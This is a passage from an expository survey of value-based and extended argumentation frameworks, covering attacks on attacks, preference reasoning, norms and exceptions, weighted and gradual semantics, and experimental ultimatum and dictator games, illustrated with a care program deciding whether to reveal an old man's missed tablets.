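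If two arguments she wants to keep conflict, she must first declare a preference that makes the attack between them fail. The opponent then names an outside argument that defeats one of hers, and she tries four replies in order:

1. Add an optional argument that defeats the attacker under any ranking compatible with her commitments, and that doesn't conflict with her position.
2. Rank the value of her own argument above the attacker's.
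3. Add an optional argument that doesn't conflict with her position, and rank its value above the attacker's.
4. Add an optional argument that does conflict with her position, and declare whatever preferences remove the conflict and make its attack succeed.

The order leaves her more choices later. She may have to defend a new argument, but Bench-Capon and colleagues think a new preference restricts her more, because all her later replies must respect it.

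Suppose a minister wants cameras in order to save lives, and an opponent objects that they reduce freedom. No optional argument attacks this objection, so she uses the second reply and ranks life above freedom. The opponent could point out that education also saves lives, but her argument already attacks the education argument and has the same value, so she needs no further preference. She has committed herself only to ranking life above freedom, and can leave budget and compliance unranked. If she had wanted to keep the life arguments for both cameras and education, she would have failed at the start, because they attack each other and no ranking can block attacks between arguments with the same value.

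In Bench-Capon and colleagues' worked example, a person starts with eight arguments she wants to keep and no ranking of five values. By the end, she has added three optional arguments and ranked four of the values. The fifth ranks below the top two, but its order relative to the other two is not fixed. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that if she wins, at least one ranking supports her position. They also prove that if a suitable position exists, some sequence of moves will reach it, though a bad choice may force her to backtrack.

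The minister's preference also commits her in other debates. If the police later want to track mobile phones to save lives, she can't appeal to freedom to defeat their argument without giving up her defence of cameras. A preference for one particular argument over another would not commit her in this way.

But she chose her conclusions before her ranking, so the dialogue can also help people rationalize what they already wanted. The requirement of consistency restrains her more when many arguments share a few values. With four values and dozens of arguments, each preference settles many conflicts. If every argument had its own value, she could defend her favourites one at a time.

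### The charge of relativism

A critic may object that this makes morality relative to an audience. Selfish Hal also has a ranking, and it makes his argument for letting Carla die acceptable. If the method can only show what follows from each ranking, it seems to give no basis for judging his answer worse than anyone else's.

Calling an argument acceptable to an audience describes what that audience is committed to without endorsing it. An analyst can establish that selfish Hal's ranking supports keeping his money and still condemn the ranking. People can still be wrong under this method if they are mistaken about the facts, defend an indefensible argument, or combine arguments that no single ranking supports together, as Christie does. The method also helps to locate a disagreement. Two ministers who disagree about whether cameras are justified as a way to save lives may find that they disagree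 only about whether drivers will slow down. If they agree on the facts, their dispute is about whether life ranks above freedom, and they can stop arguing about road safety in general.

Someone who believes that moral questions have right answers can also use value-based argumentation. She can hold that one ranking of values is correct, or that some rankings are unacceptable, and exclude the rankings she rejects from the set of audiences. But her reasons for excluding them have to come from outside the framework. Atkinson and Bench-Capon likewise had to stipulate that an action is impermissible if only the selfish ordering justifies it.

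Objective acceptability does not supply the missing standard either. It means agreement across the rankings considered, given the arguments that someone has put into the graph, and a new argument can end that agreement. In the six-argument version of Hal's case, both audiences accept that poverty is no defence for theft. Adding the argument that Carla has plenty of insulin defeats the danger objection. The necessity argument then defeats the claim about poverty and theft for anyone who puts life first, so that claim is no longer objectively acceptable. Whether everyone must accept a general claim about theft therefore depends on how much insulin Carla has.

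Jackson, Luck and Black, in *Modelling Moral Debate using Reason-based Abstract Argumentation Theory*, describe the lack of universal criteria for assessing moral reasoning as a general difficulty for formal models of moral debate. Their own model is a game that involves human moral judgements. People who can keep talking benefit from knowing exactly where they disagree, even if they never settle it. The care program can't stay neutral, because even saying nothing when the daughter asks about the tablets amounts to putting confidentiality first.

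## Arguing about which value should come first

If the care program has to put either health or confidentiality first, the people it affects will want to argue for one or the other. The old man may say that he mentioned the tablets only because he trusted the program to keep quiet. His daughter may answer that he signed up for the service because he was worried about his heart. In a VAF, reasons like these can't change how the values are ordered, because the orderings come from outside the framework and its arguments can't attack them. Modgil's *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009) extends Dung's theory so that a preference is itself an argument, which other arguments can attack.

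### Attacks on attacks

An extended argumentation framework is a triple (AR, attacks, D). AR and attacks are the same as in Dung's framework, and D is a set of pairs (C, (A, B)), where C attacks the attack from A to B. C is a reason for preferring B to A, so it counts against treating A as a successful objection to B, but not against A itself. If one argument attacks the attack from A to B and another attacks the attack from B to A, they support opposite preferences, so the definition requires them to attack each other.

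In the care example, t (tell the daughter) and k (keep the secret) attack each other. Let h be the argument that health comes first and c the argument that confidentiality comes first. Then h attacks k's attack on t, c attacks t's attack on k, and h and c attack each other. This gives two preferred extensions, {t, h} and {k, c}, and an empty grounded extension. The program still can't choose, but each preferred extension now includes both an option and the preference that supports it.

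Suppose the old man agreed in writing, when he signed up, that the program should put his heart condition before his privacy. Call this argument e. It attacks c's attack on h, so h defeats c and c no longer defeats h. Because h is accepted, k's attack on t fails, and the only preferred extension is {t, h, e}. The program tells the daughter, and if the old man asks why health came first, it can point to the agreement.

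The definition of acceptability must change slightly. In Dung's framework, t could defend itself by attacking k back. Here c blocks that counterattack, so {t} alone is not admissible. It needs h, which defeats c. In general, a counterattack counts only if the set of arguments also defeats everything that blocks it, and those defeats must meet the same condition.

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, explain why h should not attack k directly. Suppose the program learns that the caller is a stranger pretending to be the daughter. That fact defeats t, so the program no longer has a reason to break the man's confidence and should accept k. If h attacked k directly, k would stay defeated even though t had been defeated too.

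Preferences can also concern evidence. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, give the example of two people discussing the weather in London when the BBC forecasts sunshine and CNN forecasts rain. One prefers the BBC because it is more trustworthy, and the other prefers CNN because statistics show that it is more accurate. The second then argues that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instincts about trust, and the rain forecast wins. A VAF can't settle a dispute like this, because both forecasts have the same value, truth. An extended framework could likewise settle the dispute over whether the old man has restarted his tablets, if someone argued that a pill count is more reliable than his word.

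### Rewriting the framework

Dung's algorithms don't cover attacks on attacks, but Modgil and Bench-Capon show how to turn them into ordinary attacks. They replace each attack from A to B with a chain in which A attacks the statement "A is rejected", which attacks the statement "A defeats B", which attacks B. Any argument that attacked the original attack now attacks "A defeats B". An attack can therefore fail either because A is rejected or because there is a good reason to prefer B.

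The five arguments in the care example become thirteen, with fifteen ordinary attacks. Nothing attacks e, so the program accepts it, and e defeats "c defeats h". Nothing else attacks h, so the program accepts h, which defeats "k defeats t". Nothing else attacks t, so the program accepts t as well. The final extension also contains "t defeats k" and "k is rejected", so it records how the conflict ended as well as which argument the program accepted.

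To express a VAF this way, Modgil and Bench-Capon use three levels. The first contains arguments about what to do, the second contains preferences between pairs of values, and the third contains audiences, each represented as an argument for a complete ordering of the values. An argument can attack only arguments on its own level or attacks on the level below. They prove that in such layered frameworks the rewriting leaves the status of every original argument unchanged. If the third level contains every audience, an argument is objectively acceptable exactly when it is in every preferred extension.

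Without levels, the rewriting can fail. Suppose A attacks B, and B attacks that attack. B might be a contract clause stating that it overrides all objections to it. In the extended framework, the only preferred extension is {A, B}. After the rewriting, B and "A defeats B" attack each other, so there is a second preferred extension without B.

With five values, the second level needs only 20 preference arguments, but the third needs 120 audiences. Leaving out the audiences would save space, but the second level alone doesn't ensure that preferences are consistent with one another. Of the eight possible combinations of pairwise preferences among three values, two are circular, such as life over liberty, liberty over property and property over life. No two preferences in such a circle attack each other, so an extension can contain all three.

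The main gain is that existing dialogue games for Dung's framework now handle values too. In the ring of three arguments, where a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a, both audiences accept c, but earlier games for VAFs forced anyone defending c to commit to a ranking. In the rewritten framework, the defender can first answer b's attack by ranking c's value higher. Her opponent has to reply with the opposite ranking. She then withdraws hers and defends c with a, which defeats b. Her opponent cannot reply that c defeats a, because his own ranking blocks that attack, so she wins without committing to any ranking.

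### Reasons for a ranking in the wild animal cases

A preference argument needs some content if it is to persuade anyone. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Case Law in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, suggest that it might cite a precedent in which a court relied on the same preference, or appeal to the thought that nobody should die of poverty. They return to the dispute over the fox and related cases, using five values: clear law, useful activity, economic activity, property rights, and the principle that courts should not make law. They argue for an ordering by giving reasons that each exclude some of the 120 possible ones:

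| Ranking | Reason | Orderings excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Economic activity above useful activity | economic benefits are tangible and measurable | 60 |
| Clear law above economic activity | unclear rights cause litigation where no specific law protects the activity | 60 |
| Property rights above clear law | courts must apply specific legislation where it exists | 60 |
| Courts should not make law, above everything | judges must respect the constitutional limits on their power | 96 |

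Only one ordering remains after all four. It puts judicial restraint first, followed by property rights, clear law, economic activity and useful activity. Under this ordering, Post loses the fox because clear law outranks the usefulness of hunting.

Someone might object that people deserve the same protection for the fruits of their labour as for the fruits of their property, so economic activity should outrank clear law. Bench-Capon and Modgil say that a different ordering then becomes acceptable, with clear law last. But five orderings survive, and they differ on whether useful activity outranks clear law, the question that decides Post's case. A successful objection would therefore leave his case open. Bench-Capon and Modgil reply that such protection would amount to judges making law, so the fourth reason defeats the objection and restores the original ordering.

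The fourth reason is also open to attack. Livingston, the dissenting judge in *Pierson*, thought that judges should be free to set their own rule instead of following Justinian. American practice has also shifted. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court effectively struck down the death penalty. Justice Blackmun, who dissented, would have voted against the penalty as a legislator but thought it improper to do so as a judge. Four years later the Court effectively reinstated the penalty.

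The rewritten framework supports dialogue games, so Bench-Capon and Modgil can replay each case as an exchange of arguments and preferences. Keeble's side tries several arguments for his right to the ducks, including one from his livelihood, and wins because he owns the pond. Young has no pond, so his side has to argue that his rival competed unfairly. Young loses to the reply that courts shouldn't regulate competition. The same value helps the plaintiff in *Ghen v. Rich*, an 1881 case about a whale that washed ashore after Ghen had harpooned it. Whalers had a convention that such a whale belonged to the harpooner, and the court upheld it. A precedent can therefore bear on a new case with quite different facts if the same values conflict in it.

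The reasons in the table also depend on context. Clear law outranks economic activity where no specific law protects the activity, and property rights outrank clear law where legislation exists. Yet the resulting ordering applies to every case. Extended frameworks permit narrower preferences, since an argument can attack one particular attack without ranking two values in general. The old man's agreement could put health above privacy for his heart medicine but not for his cough tablets. But the more narrow preferences a program has, the less its decision in one case constrains its decision in the next.

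### Obeying and breaking norms

People who have agreed on a ranking of values often turn it into a norm so that they don't have to argue about it every time they act. Many designers of multi-agent systems implement a prohibition by removing the forbidden action from the transition diagram, which makes violation impossible. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, argue that agents in unexpected situations must be able to break norms when appropriate. Modgil and Luck, in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, warn that the whole system may suffer if agents alone decide whether to comply, but that rigid enforcement may obstruct agents' goals for no good reason.

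The 2019 paper on norms uses Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper to show how a norm can arise. In summer each can either work, to have food in winter and stay alive, or play for pleasure. Whoever ranks life above pleasure should work, but a community of pleasure-seekers might prefer a short, pleasant life. To settle this, Bench-Capon and Modgil appeal to a higher principle. The psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs puts survival on the first level and this sort of pleasure on the fifth, so life outranks pleasure if more basic needs come first. The pleasure-seekers can reject that condition, however, and a theory of what motivates people doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

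The community can then adopt the norm that everyone must work in summer. In the framework, the norm is an argument that attacks the argument for playing, and it replaces the reasons for adopting it. Bench-Capon and Modgil add a second norm against giving food in winter to those who played, because agents stop following a norm if violations go unpunished. Under this second norm, the grasshopper is left to die, even though the community adopted the first norm to preserve life.

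A norm requiring people to work should not count against those who can't. Bench-Capon and Modgil represent an exception as an attack on the norm's attack. The norm still holds, and someone who relies on the exception does not violate it. The exception usually leaves people free to act on their own preferences. If the community wants to forbid sick people from working, the exception also has to attack the argument for working.

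A justified violation has a different structure, because an argument from values defeats the norm itself. Suppose a driver mounts the pavement to avoid an accident, and the traffic rules have no exception for this. The driver has to reason from the values at stake, and breaks the norm with a reason that justifies or at least excuses the violation. If such situations are common, lawmakers may turn the reason into an exception.

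The care program may need the same distinction. Suppose it has a norm against repeating confidences, with an exception for anything the man has agreed to share. If he has agreed, the program can tell his daughter about the tablets without breaking the norm. If he has not agreed and collapses, the program can still tell the ambulance crew because life outranks confidentiality, but its records should show that it broke a norm and why.

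Bench-Capon and Modgil's longest example comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It puts privacy above law enforcement but allows searches with a warrant. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court accepted an exception for cars, because a car carrying contraband could leave the jurisdiction before the police obtained a warrant. Later cases raised the question of whether the exception still applied if the police had time to get one:

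- The possibility of getting a warrant attacks the exception.
- People expect less privacy in a car on a public road, where officers may stop and inspect it anyway. This attacks the attack from the warrant argument, so the exception stands.
- If the car is on private land, the argument about lower expectations fails. The warrant argument then defeats the exception, and the police need a warrant.

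Even where the exception applies, the police may choose to get a warrant. The exception only means that the amendment no longer settles the matter, so the choice depends on how the police themselves rank privacy and law enforcement.

The framework does not determine which facts belong under which argument. In *California v. Carney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether people expect less privacy in a motor home. Justice Stevens thought they expect more privacy there than in luggage, which the police could not search without a warrant. The majority held that a motor home being used as a vehicle was like any other car.

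### Deadlock and the cost of computing

Reasons for a preference can also conflict. Suppose the old man has since told the program that he wants every confidence kept, whatever he signed. This new argument attacks h's attack on c, while the agreement still attacks c's attack on h. The two arguments support opposite rankings, so they attack each other. The program again has two preferred extensions and an empty grounded extension, but the disagreement is now about which value should come first.

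Someone could add a further level, for instance by arguing that recent wishes should override old agreements. Modgil and Bench-Capon allow a fourth level for preferences between audiences. But every layered framework has a top level, where no argument attacks an attack. A tie there can end within the framework only if an ordinary argument defeats one side, for example by showing that the man was confused when he changed his mind. Otherwise the program needs a rule from outside it, such as asking a person to decide.

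A tie need not affect every decision. If courts can't agree whether economic activity outranks clear law, Keeble still wins, because his case rests on property. How someone draws the attacks also matters. Bench-Capon and Modgil draw a one-way attack, in which the argument about the fruits of labour defeats the argument for clear law. Since the two arguments contradict each other, one could equally draw the attack in both directions. The argument about the fruits of labour would then produce a tie until the argument about judicial restraint defeated it.

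Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon show in *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks* that much of the computation is no harder than in Dung's framework. A program can find the grounded extension, or check whether a set of arguments is admissible, in polynomial time. As in Dung's framework, deciding whether some preferred extension contains a given argument is NP-complete, and deciding whether all of them do belongs to a class that researchers believe to be harder.

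In Dung's framework, every preferred extension contains the grounded extension, but in an extended framework, a preferred extension may not. A program that acts only on the grounded extension to be cautious could then rely on an argument that some preferred extension leaves out. Deciding whether a given framework has this defect is NP-hard. The proof uses frameworks in which some arguments attack the attacks on themselves, and the levels used for VAFs rule this out.

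Even with levels, it can be hard to compute whether any preferences would let a minister accept several arguments together when some of them attack others. In a VAF a program can answer quickly, because each conflict requires one particular ranking of two values. In an extended framework, several reasons may block the same attack, and a reason that resolves one conflict may contradict the reason needed for another. Dunne and colleagues prove that deciding whether a compatible combination of reasons exists is NP-complete, even with only two levels.

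## When values are promoted more or less: degrees, sums and weights

Reasons for a ranking can settle which value matters more, but a value-based framework also leaves out how much of each value is at stake and whether several lesser reasons together outweigh a greater one. Two cases from the care program show why these omissions matter. In one, the old man skips a cough tablet and asks the program not to mention it. In the other, he takes his heart tablets a few hours late every day. His daughter could get him to take them on time, but she would also start organising his mornings, so telling her would reduce his independence as well as break his confidence.

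Suppose the designers score how far telling the daughter would promote or demote each value, on a scale from 0 to 10. They weight health at 3, confidentiality at 2 and independence at 1, in line with the program's ranking. The numbers are only illustrative:

| Case | Health gained | Confidentiality lost | Independence lost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cough tablet | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
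| Late heart tablets | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 − 6 − 4 = −1 |

Both totals are negative, so on these numbers the program should keep quiet. Under a VAF with the same ranking, it would tell the daughter in both cases, because health ranks first and every attack on the argument from health fails. With the cough tablet, the VAF doesn't account for how slight the gain is when the breach of confidence is substantial. With the heart tablets, neither confidentiality (6) nor independence (4) outweighs health (9) alone, but together they total 10. Researchers call this combining of reasons accrual.

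An argument cannot reflect how much an action promotes a value, because each transition is labelled only with whether it promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. Objections cannot add up either. If an audience ranks health first, it deletes each objection to a health-based argument that rests on a lower value, however many there are.

### Adding labels

Designers can work around part of this by adding values, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon did when they gave the farmer at the river a separate, lower-ranked value for minor progress. The care program's designers could likewise split health into serious health and minor health and rank confidentiality between them, so that the program would keep the cough tablet confidential.

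Splitting each value into a serious and a minor form makes the ranking longer. With three values, the number of possible orderings rises from six to 90, even if every serious form must rank above its own minor form. The split doesn't help with the heart tablets either. If the gain counts as serious, it defeats both objections, and if it counts as minor, confidentiality alone is enough to defeat it. On the numbers in the table, each result gives either the wrong answer or the wrong reason.

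The designers could represent accrual by writing a single argument for silence that cites both confidentiality and independence, and ranking that pair as if it were one value. But ten values have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and someone would have to rank each one.

Ranking combinations separately does have the advantage of allowing for reasons that don't simply add up. In his work on accrual, Prakken discusses a runner for whom heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, although rain on a hot day may be pleasant. Reasons can also overlap. If the old man wants to keep his daughter from knowing mainly because she would take over his mornings, then his losses of confidentiality and independence are partly the same loss, and adding 6 and 4 counts the shared part twice.

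### Arguments that carry several values

Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, let one argument promote several values, or none. This immediately raises the question of what it means to prefer one value to another. In a VAF, it means that every argument for the preferred value ranks above every argument for the other. If an argument can promote both values, that reading would require it to rank above itself. Kaci and van der Torre therefore consider two weaker readings:

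- **Best against best.** The highest-ranked argument for the preferred value ranks above the highest-ranked argument for the other.
- **Worst against worst.** The lowest-ranked argument for the preferred value ranks above the lowest-ranked argument for the other.

Many rankings of the arguments may satisfy such preferences, so a rule has to choose one. An optimistic rule, which ranks each argument as high as the preferences allow, is used when the preferences compare the best arguments promoting each value, and a pessimistic rule, which ranks each argument as low as they allow, is used when they compare the worst.

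The running example is about whether to watch a football match the night before an exam. The audience prefers education to enjoyment, health to short-term pleasure, and company to being alone. Under the optimistic rule, the audience accepts two arguments against watching, one based on the exam and one based on having already watched too much television. Under the pessimistic rule, the exam argument only ties with the argument that the viewer wants to discuss the match with friends, and the grounded extension then doesn't settle whether to watch. The arguments, attacks and stated preferences are the same under both rules, which differ only in how the audience reads "preferred".

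This method doesn't produce accrual in the heart tablets case. If one argument for silence promotes both confidentiality and independence, the second value doesn't raise that argument's rank. Health ranks above both values, and only the argument for telling promotes health, so telling ranks above silence on either reading. Kaci and van der Torre leave the question of how arguments reinforce one another to later work.

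The method does change the result if the argument for silence also promotes health, because the man will go on reporting his symptoms only if he trusts the program. Under the optimistic rule, the program still tells the daughter. Under worst against worst, every argument for health must rank above the argument for silence. Since that argument now promotes health too, it would have to rank above itself, which is impossible even though the ranking of the values is consistent. In such cases Kaci and van der Torre treat the arguments as equals, so telling and silence defeat each other and the program has no answer.

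### Weights and thresholds

In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give each value v a weight w. Each joint action promotes or demotes v to an extent e, which is negative for a demotion. The utility of the joint action is the sum of e × w over all the values, which gives the −5 and −1 in the table above. An agent using this method therefore keeps quiet in both cases.

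Because the result of an action may depend on other agents, they also include a probability. Let p be the probability of the outcome the agent hopes for. They assume that if this outcome fails, the worst one possible occurs:

expected utility = p × (utility of the hoped-for outcome) + (1 − p) × (utility of the worst outcome)

With more than two possible outcomes, this gives a lower bound, since something better than the worst may happen.

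Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. They measure gains and losses from 1, the amount a player can guarantee by defecting. A player who cares only about her own money does better by defecting, whatever the other player does.

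Suppose she gives the other player's money half the weight of her own. Cooperating is then worth 3 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, while defecting is worth 3.5 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects. Cooperation has the higher expected utility if the chance that he cooperates is below 0.67. If the weight is 0.35, that limit falls to about 0.3. She should always defect if the weight is below 0.25 and always cooperate if it is above two-thirds. If she keeps the weight of 0.5 but also counts guilt at defecting against a cooperator, with the same weight as her own money, cooperation is always better.

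Players can argue about these weights. Atkinson and Bench-Capon supply critical questions about whether a value is relevant, whether one is missing, and whether a weight is too high or too low. A player defending a recommendation can reply that it would hold even with a lower weight, so the debate shows how much the recommendation depends on the disputed number. For the cough tablet, telling the daughter would be right only if the weight of health rose from 3 to more than 8. For the heart tablets, anything above 3⅓ would be enough. There is therefore good reason to be confident in the first result but very little in the second.

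The questions help people test a weight, but they don't supply one. The program's designers still have to justify each weight and say what a loss of 4 on the independence scale means. One option is to have a program estimate the weights from past decisions.

A threshold requires fewer numbers. *States, goals and values* distinguishes people who always want more of a good from people who want enough of it. For someone who wants enough, an action promotes the value only if the present level is below a threshold, and demotes it only if the level would fall below that threshold. Suppose two workers rank money above leisure and have enough of both, but one always wants more money and the other only wants enough. If their employer offers overtime that would still leave them enough leisure, the first accepts and the second refuses. A pay rise won't persuade the second worker, but *States, goals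 and values* points out that a pay cut might, because it could take his income below the threshold.

If the care program's designers set a threshold for health, missing a cough tablet leaves the man above it, so the program has no argument from health for telling his daughter and doesn't tell her. If taking his heart tablets late leaves him below the threshold, the program does have that argument, which defeats each objection separately, so the objections still can't be added together against it. The program still gives a plain yes or no, but two men with almost the same health may get opposite answers.

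### Proportionality without numbers

Courts have long weighed values without assigning them numbers. A court that reviews a restriction on a right may apply a test of proportionality, which usually requires that the restriction has a legitimate aim, that it helps to achieve that aim, that no less harmful measure would achieve the aim as well, and that the benefit is worth the harm. Giovanni Sartor has analysed this test as reasoning about magnitudes that have no numbers. This reasoning needs only comparisons, such as that one measure protects health better than another, or that a loss is more serious than a gain.

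The program could instead remind the man to take the cough tablet. If a reminder works as well as telling his daughter, it protects his health equally and his confidentiality better. Telling her then fails the test of necessity, and nobody has to rank health against confidentiality. A VAF may miss this because it uses its ranking to settle each conflict between two arguments, without checking for an option that is at least as good on every value.

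If the man ignores reminders, the program has to compare the benefit of telling with the harm. A past judgement against telling can help if the case for telling was at least as strong then. Suppose everyone agrees the program was right not to reveal a missed vitamin pill, although the pill mattered more to his health than the cough tablet does and the confidence mattered less to him. Then the program should not reveal the missed cough tablet either.

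The same reasoning doesn't settle the case of the heart tablets. Suppose everyone agrees that the health gain outweighs the loss of confidentiality alone, and also the loss of independence alone. It doesn't follow that the gain outweighs both losses together, or that it doesn't. A person can weigh the combination directly, as judges do, but someone who disagrees can't be shown to have contradicted the earlier judgements. Because reasoning without numbers avoids false precision, it sometimes gives no answer.

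### A budget for ignoring attacks

Dunne, Anthony Hunter and others proposed weighted argument systems, in which each attack has a positive weight. The reasoner has an inconsistency budget, β, which is the total weight of attacks it may ignore. A set of arguments is a β-grounded extension if it is the grounded extension after removing attacks whose weights total at most β. With a budget of 0, the system is equivalent to Dung's framework.

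Let t be the argument for telling the daughter, k the argument from confidentiality and i the argument from independence, and let each attack have its attacker's weight from the table. For the cough tablet, t attacks k with weight 3 and k attacks t with weight 8. With no budget, the grounded extension is empty. A budget of 3 is enough to ignore t's attack on k. The extension is then {k}, so the program doesn't tell the daughter. Accepting t requires ignoring k's attack, which takes a budget of 8.

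For the heart tablets, t attacks both k and i with weight 9, k attacks t with weight 6, and i attacks t with weight 4. To accept t, the program has to ignore both attacks on it, which have a total weight of 10. To keep quiet, it only has to ignore t's attack on k, which has weight 9. Nothing then attacks k, so k defeats t, which defends i, and the extension is {k, i}. Here the lesser reasons do add up, because accepting t means ignoring every attack on it. If independence were not at stake, the program would only have to ignore an attack of weight 6 to accept t, and it would tell the daughter.

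The answer depends on the budget as well as on the weights. With a budget of 8, the program can accept nothing about the heart tablets. With 9 it can accept silence, and with 10 it can accept silence or telling, depending on which attacks it ignores. Choosing the option that needs the smallest budget avoids having to set one in advance, but this too treats the weights as exact enough to distinguish 9 from 10. The method is also harder to compute, because deciding whether a given argument can be accepted by ignoring attacks within the budget is NP-complete.

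### Strengths in place of verdicts

All of these methods finally accept an argument or don't. A gradual semantics instead gives each argument a strength, usually a number between 0 and 1. One of the oldest, the h-categoriser of Philippe Besnard and Hunter, uses this formula:

strength of A = 1 / (1 + the sum of the strengths of A's attackers)

The h-categoriser gives an argument that nothing attacks a strength of 1. If that argument attacks a second, the second has strength 1/2, and if the second attacks a third, the third has strength 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Dung's framework accepts the third argument as fully as the first, because the first defends it. Under the h-categoriser, an argument that is attacked but defended is weaker than one that is never attacked. The effect of attacks also accumulates, so ten attacks at full strength reduce an argument's strength to about 0.09. This is a problem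 if all ten are the same objection in different words.

Quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks add two things. They are bipolar because arguments can support one another as well as attack one another, and they give each argument a base score, which is its strength before anyone considers its attackers and supporters. A standard formula for computing the final strength, the quadratic energy model, comes from Nico Potyka. For an argument with base score b, let E be the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers, and let h = E² / (1 + E²). Then:

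- If E is positive or zero, strength = b + (1 − b) × h.
- If E is negative, strength = b − b × h.

The cough tablet example has three arguments. The claim that the program should tell the daughter has a base score of 0.5, which favours neither side. The argument from health supports it with a base score of 0.3, and the argument from confidentiality attacks it with 0.8. These scores are the weighted figures from the table divided by ten. Nothing attacks or supports the two reasons, so they keep their base scores. E is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and h is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The strength of the claim is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

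For the heart tablets, health supports the claim with 0.9, and confidentiality and independence attack it with 0.6 and 0.4. E is −0.1 and the strength is about 0.495. If independence were not at stake, E would be 0.3 and the strength about 0.54, so the independence objection moves the claim's strength from slightly above its base score to slightly below it.

The claim that the program should tell the daughter has a final strength of 0.495, but the program must either tell her or not, so someone has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 looks natural here only because the claim's base score was 0.5. If the designers had chosen 0.6 instead, because they thought a carer should usually know, the claim's final strength for the heart tablets would be about 0.59. Choosing a base score for the claim therefore already means taking a position on the question the program has to decide. Base scores can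 come from the designers, from users' votes or, in more recent systems, from a language model.

The choice of formula can change the decision even when the arguments and scores stay the same. Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and others use a formula called DF-QuAD, which combines the strengths of attackers as if they were probabilities of independent events. Attackers with strengths 0.6 and 0.4 have a joint strength of 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76, where Potyka's formula adds them to make 1.0. Supporters combine in the same way, and the claim then moves from its base score towards 1 or 0 in proportion to the difference between the two sides. For the cough tablet, the result is 0.25, and both formulas lead to silence. For the heart tablets, support of 0.9 now exceeds opposition of 0.76, and the claim rises to 0.57. With a cut-off of 0.5, DF-QuAD therefore leads to telling the old man's daughter, while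 Potyka's formula leads to keeping his secret.

The two formulas handle accrual differently. Potyka's counts the second objection in full, while DF-QuAD applies it only to what the first objection has left. If the old man minds his daughter knowing mostly because she will take over his mornings, the two objections overlap and DF-QuAD is closer to the truth. If he would mind her knowing even if she never visited, adding them is more accurate. The designers would need to find out which is true of him to choose between the formulas, because the base scores don't contain that information.

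## Testing the model on ultimatum and dictator games

The numbers in the care example are invented, so they are not evidence of whether people choose by ranking or weighing values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon looked for evidence in two games from experimental economics, where players have few options and the stakes are small sums of money.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money between himself and a second player, who receives whatever the dictator gives. In the ultimatum game, the first player, the proposer, offers a share of the money to the second, the responder, who can accept or reject it. If she accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

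If players care only about their own money, a dictator keeps all of it and a responder accepts any offer, because a little is better than nothing. A selfish proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount he can.

### What people do

In a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, 79% of dictators with $10 to divide gave something away, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2008) reports that about 70% of dictators typically give something and that the gifts come to around a quarter of the money. It also cites Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games among the evidence that people rarely follow the selfish prediction.

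Oosterbeek and two colleagues pooled the results of 37 papers on the ultimatum game. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders' behavior varied by region, but proposers' behavior did not.

Henrich and colleagues found much larger differences when they ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies. Mean offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the money. The Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia, made the highest offers on average and rejected none. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, over three-quarters of offers were below 30%, yet responders rejected only one. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 24% of offers, and 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected both low offers and offers of more than half.

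How much people cooperate in their work and how often they trade in markets helped to explain these differences. The Lamelara go to sea in canoes with crews of a dozen or more, while Machiguenga families work almost entirely on their own.

### Rankings for a dictator

Atkinson and Bench-Capon model the dictator game as a choice among five ways of dividing 100 units. Their five values are the dictator's own money, the other player's money, the pleasure of giving, equality, and image, which the dictator loses by keeping everything. The dictator wants as much money as possible, but a gift of any size satisfies the wish to give.

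| Dictator / other player | A ranking that leads to this division |
|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | own money above all four other values |
| 70 / 30 | giving or image first, then own money, then the rest |
| 50 / 50 | equality above own money, the other's money and giving |
| 0 / 100 | the other's money above own money and equality |

They assign the fifth division, 30 for the dictator and 70 for the other player, to a dictator who ranks the other player's money above his own. But under their own conditions, this dictator has a better reason to give everything away, or to split the money equally if he ranks equality above both.

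The 70/30 row matches the most common gift in Forsythe's experiment, $3 out of $10, but only because the model has no smaller gift. If any gift satisfies the wish to give, and the dictator otherwise wants as much as possible, he should give one unit and keep 99. Some dictators in other experiments did give trivial amounts, but the model can't explain why $3 was more common than $1.

The model does better with framing, the effect of how experimenters present the game. In the usual version, neither player has any money at first. If the dictator instead starts with all 100 units and may hand some over, the possible final divisions are the same, so a theory that scores only final amounts predicts the same choice. The value-based model's prediction also depends on the starting point. For example, a dictator might rank his own money first and equality second, but be satisfied with any gain. An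 equal split promotes both values if he starts with nothing, but if he starts with 100, any gift reduces his money, so he keeps it all.

### When a responder rejects a low offer

The value-based model of the ultimatum game dates from 2012 and treats the offer and the response as two stages. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later merged them, so that each joint action consists of an offer and a response. A state records how much money each player has and whether each is content. Offers are very high (above 50%), equal (50%), fair (35% to 50%) or low (below 35%). With two possible responses to each, this gives eight joint actions:

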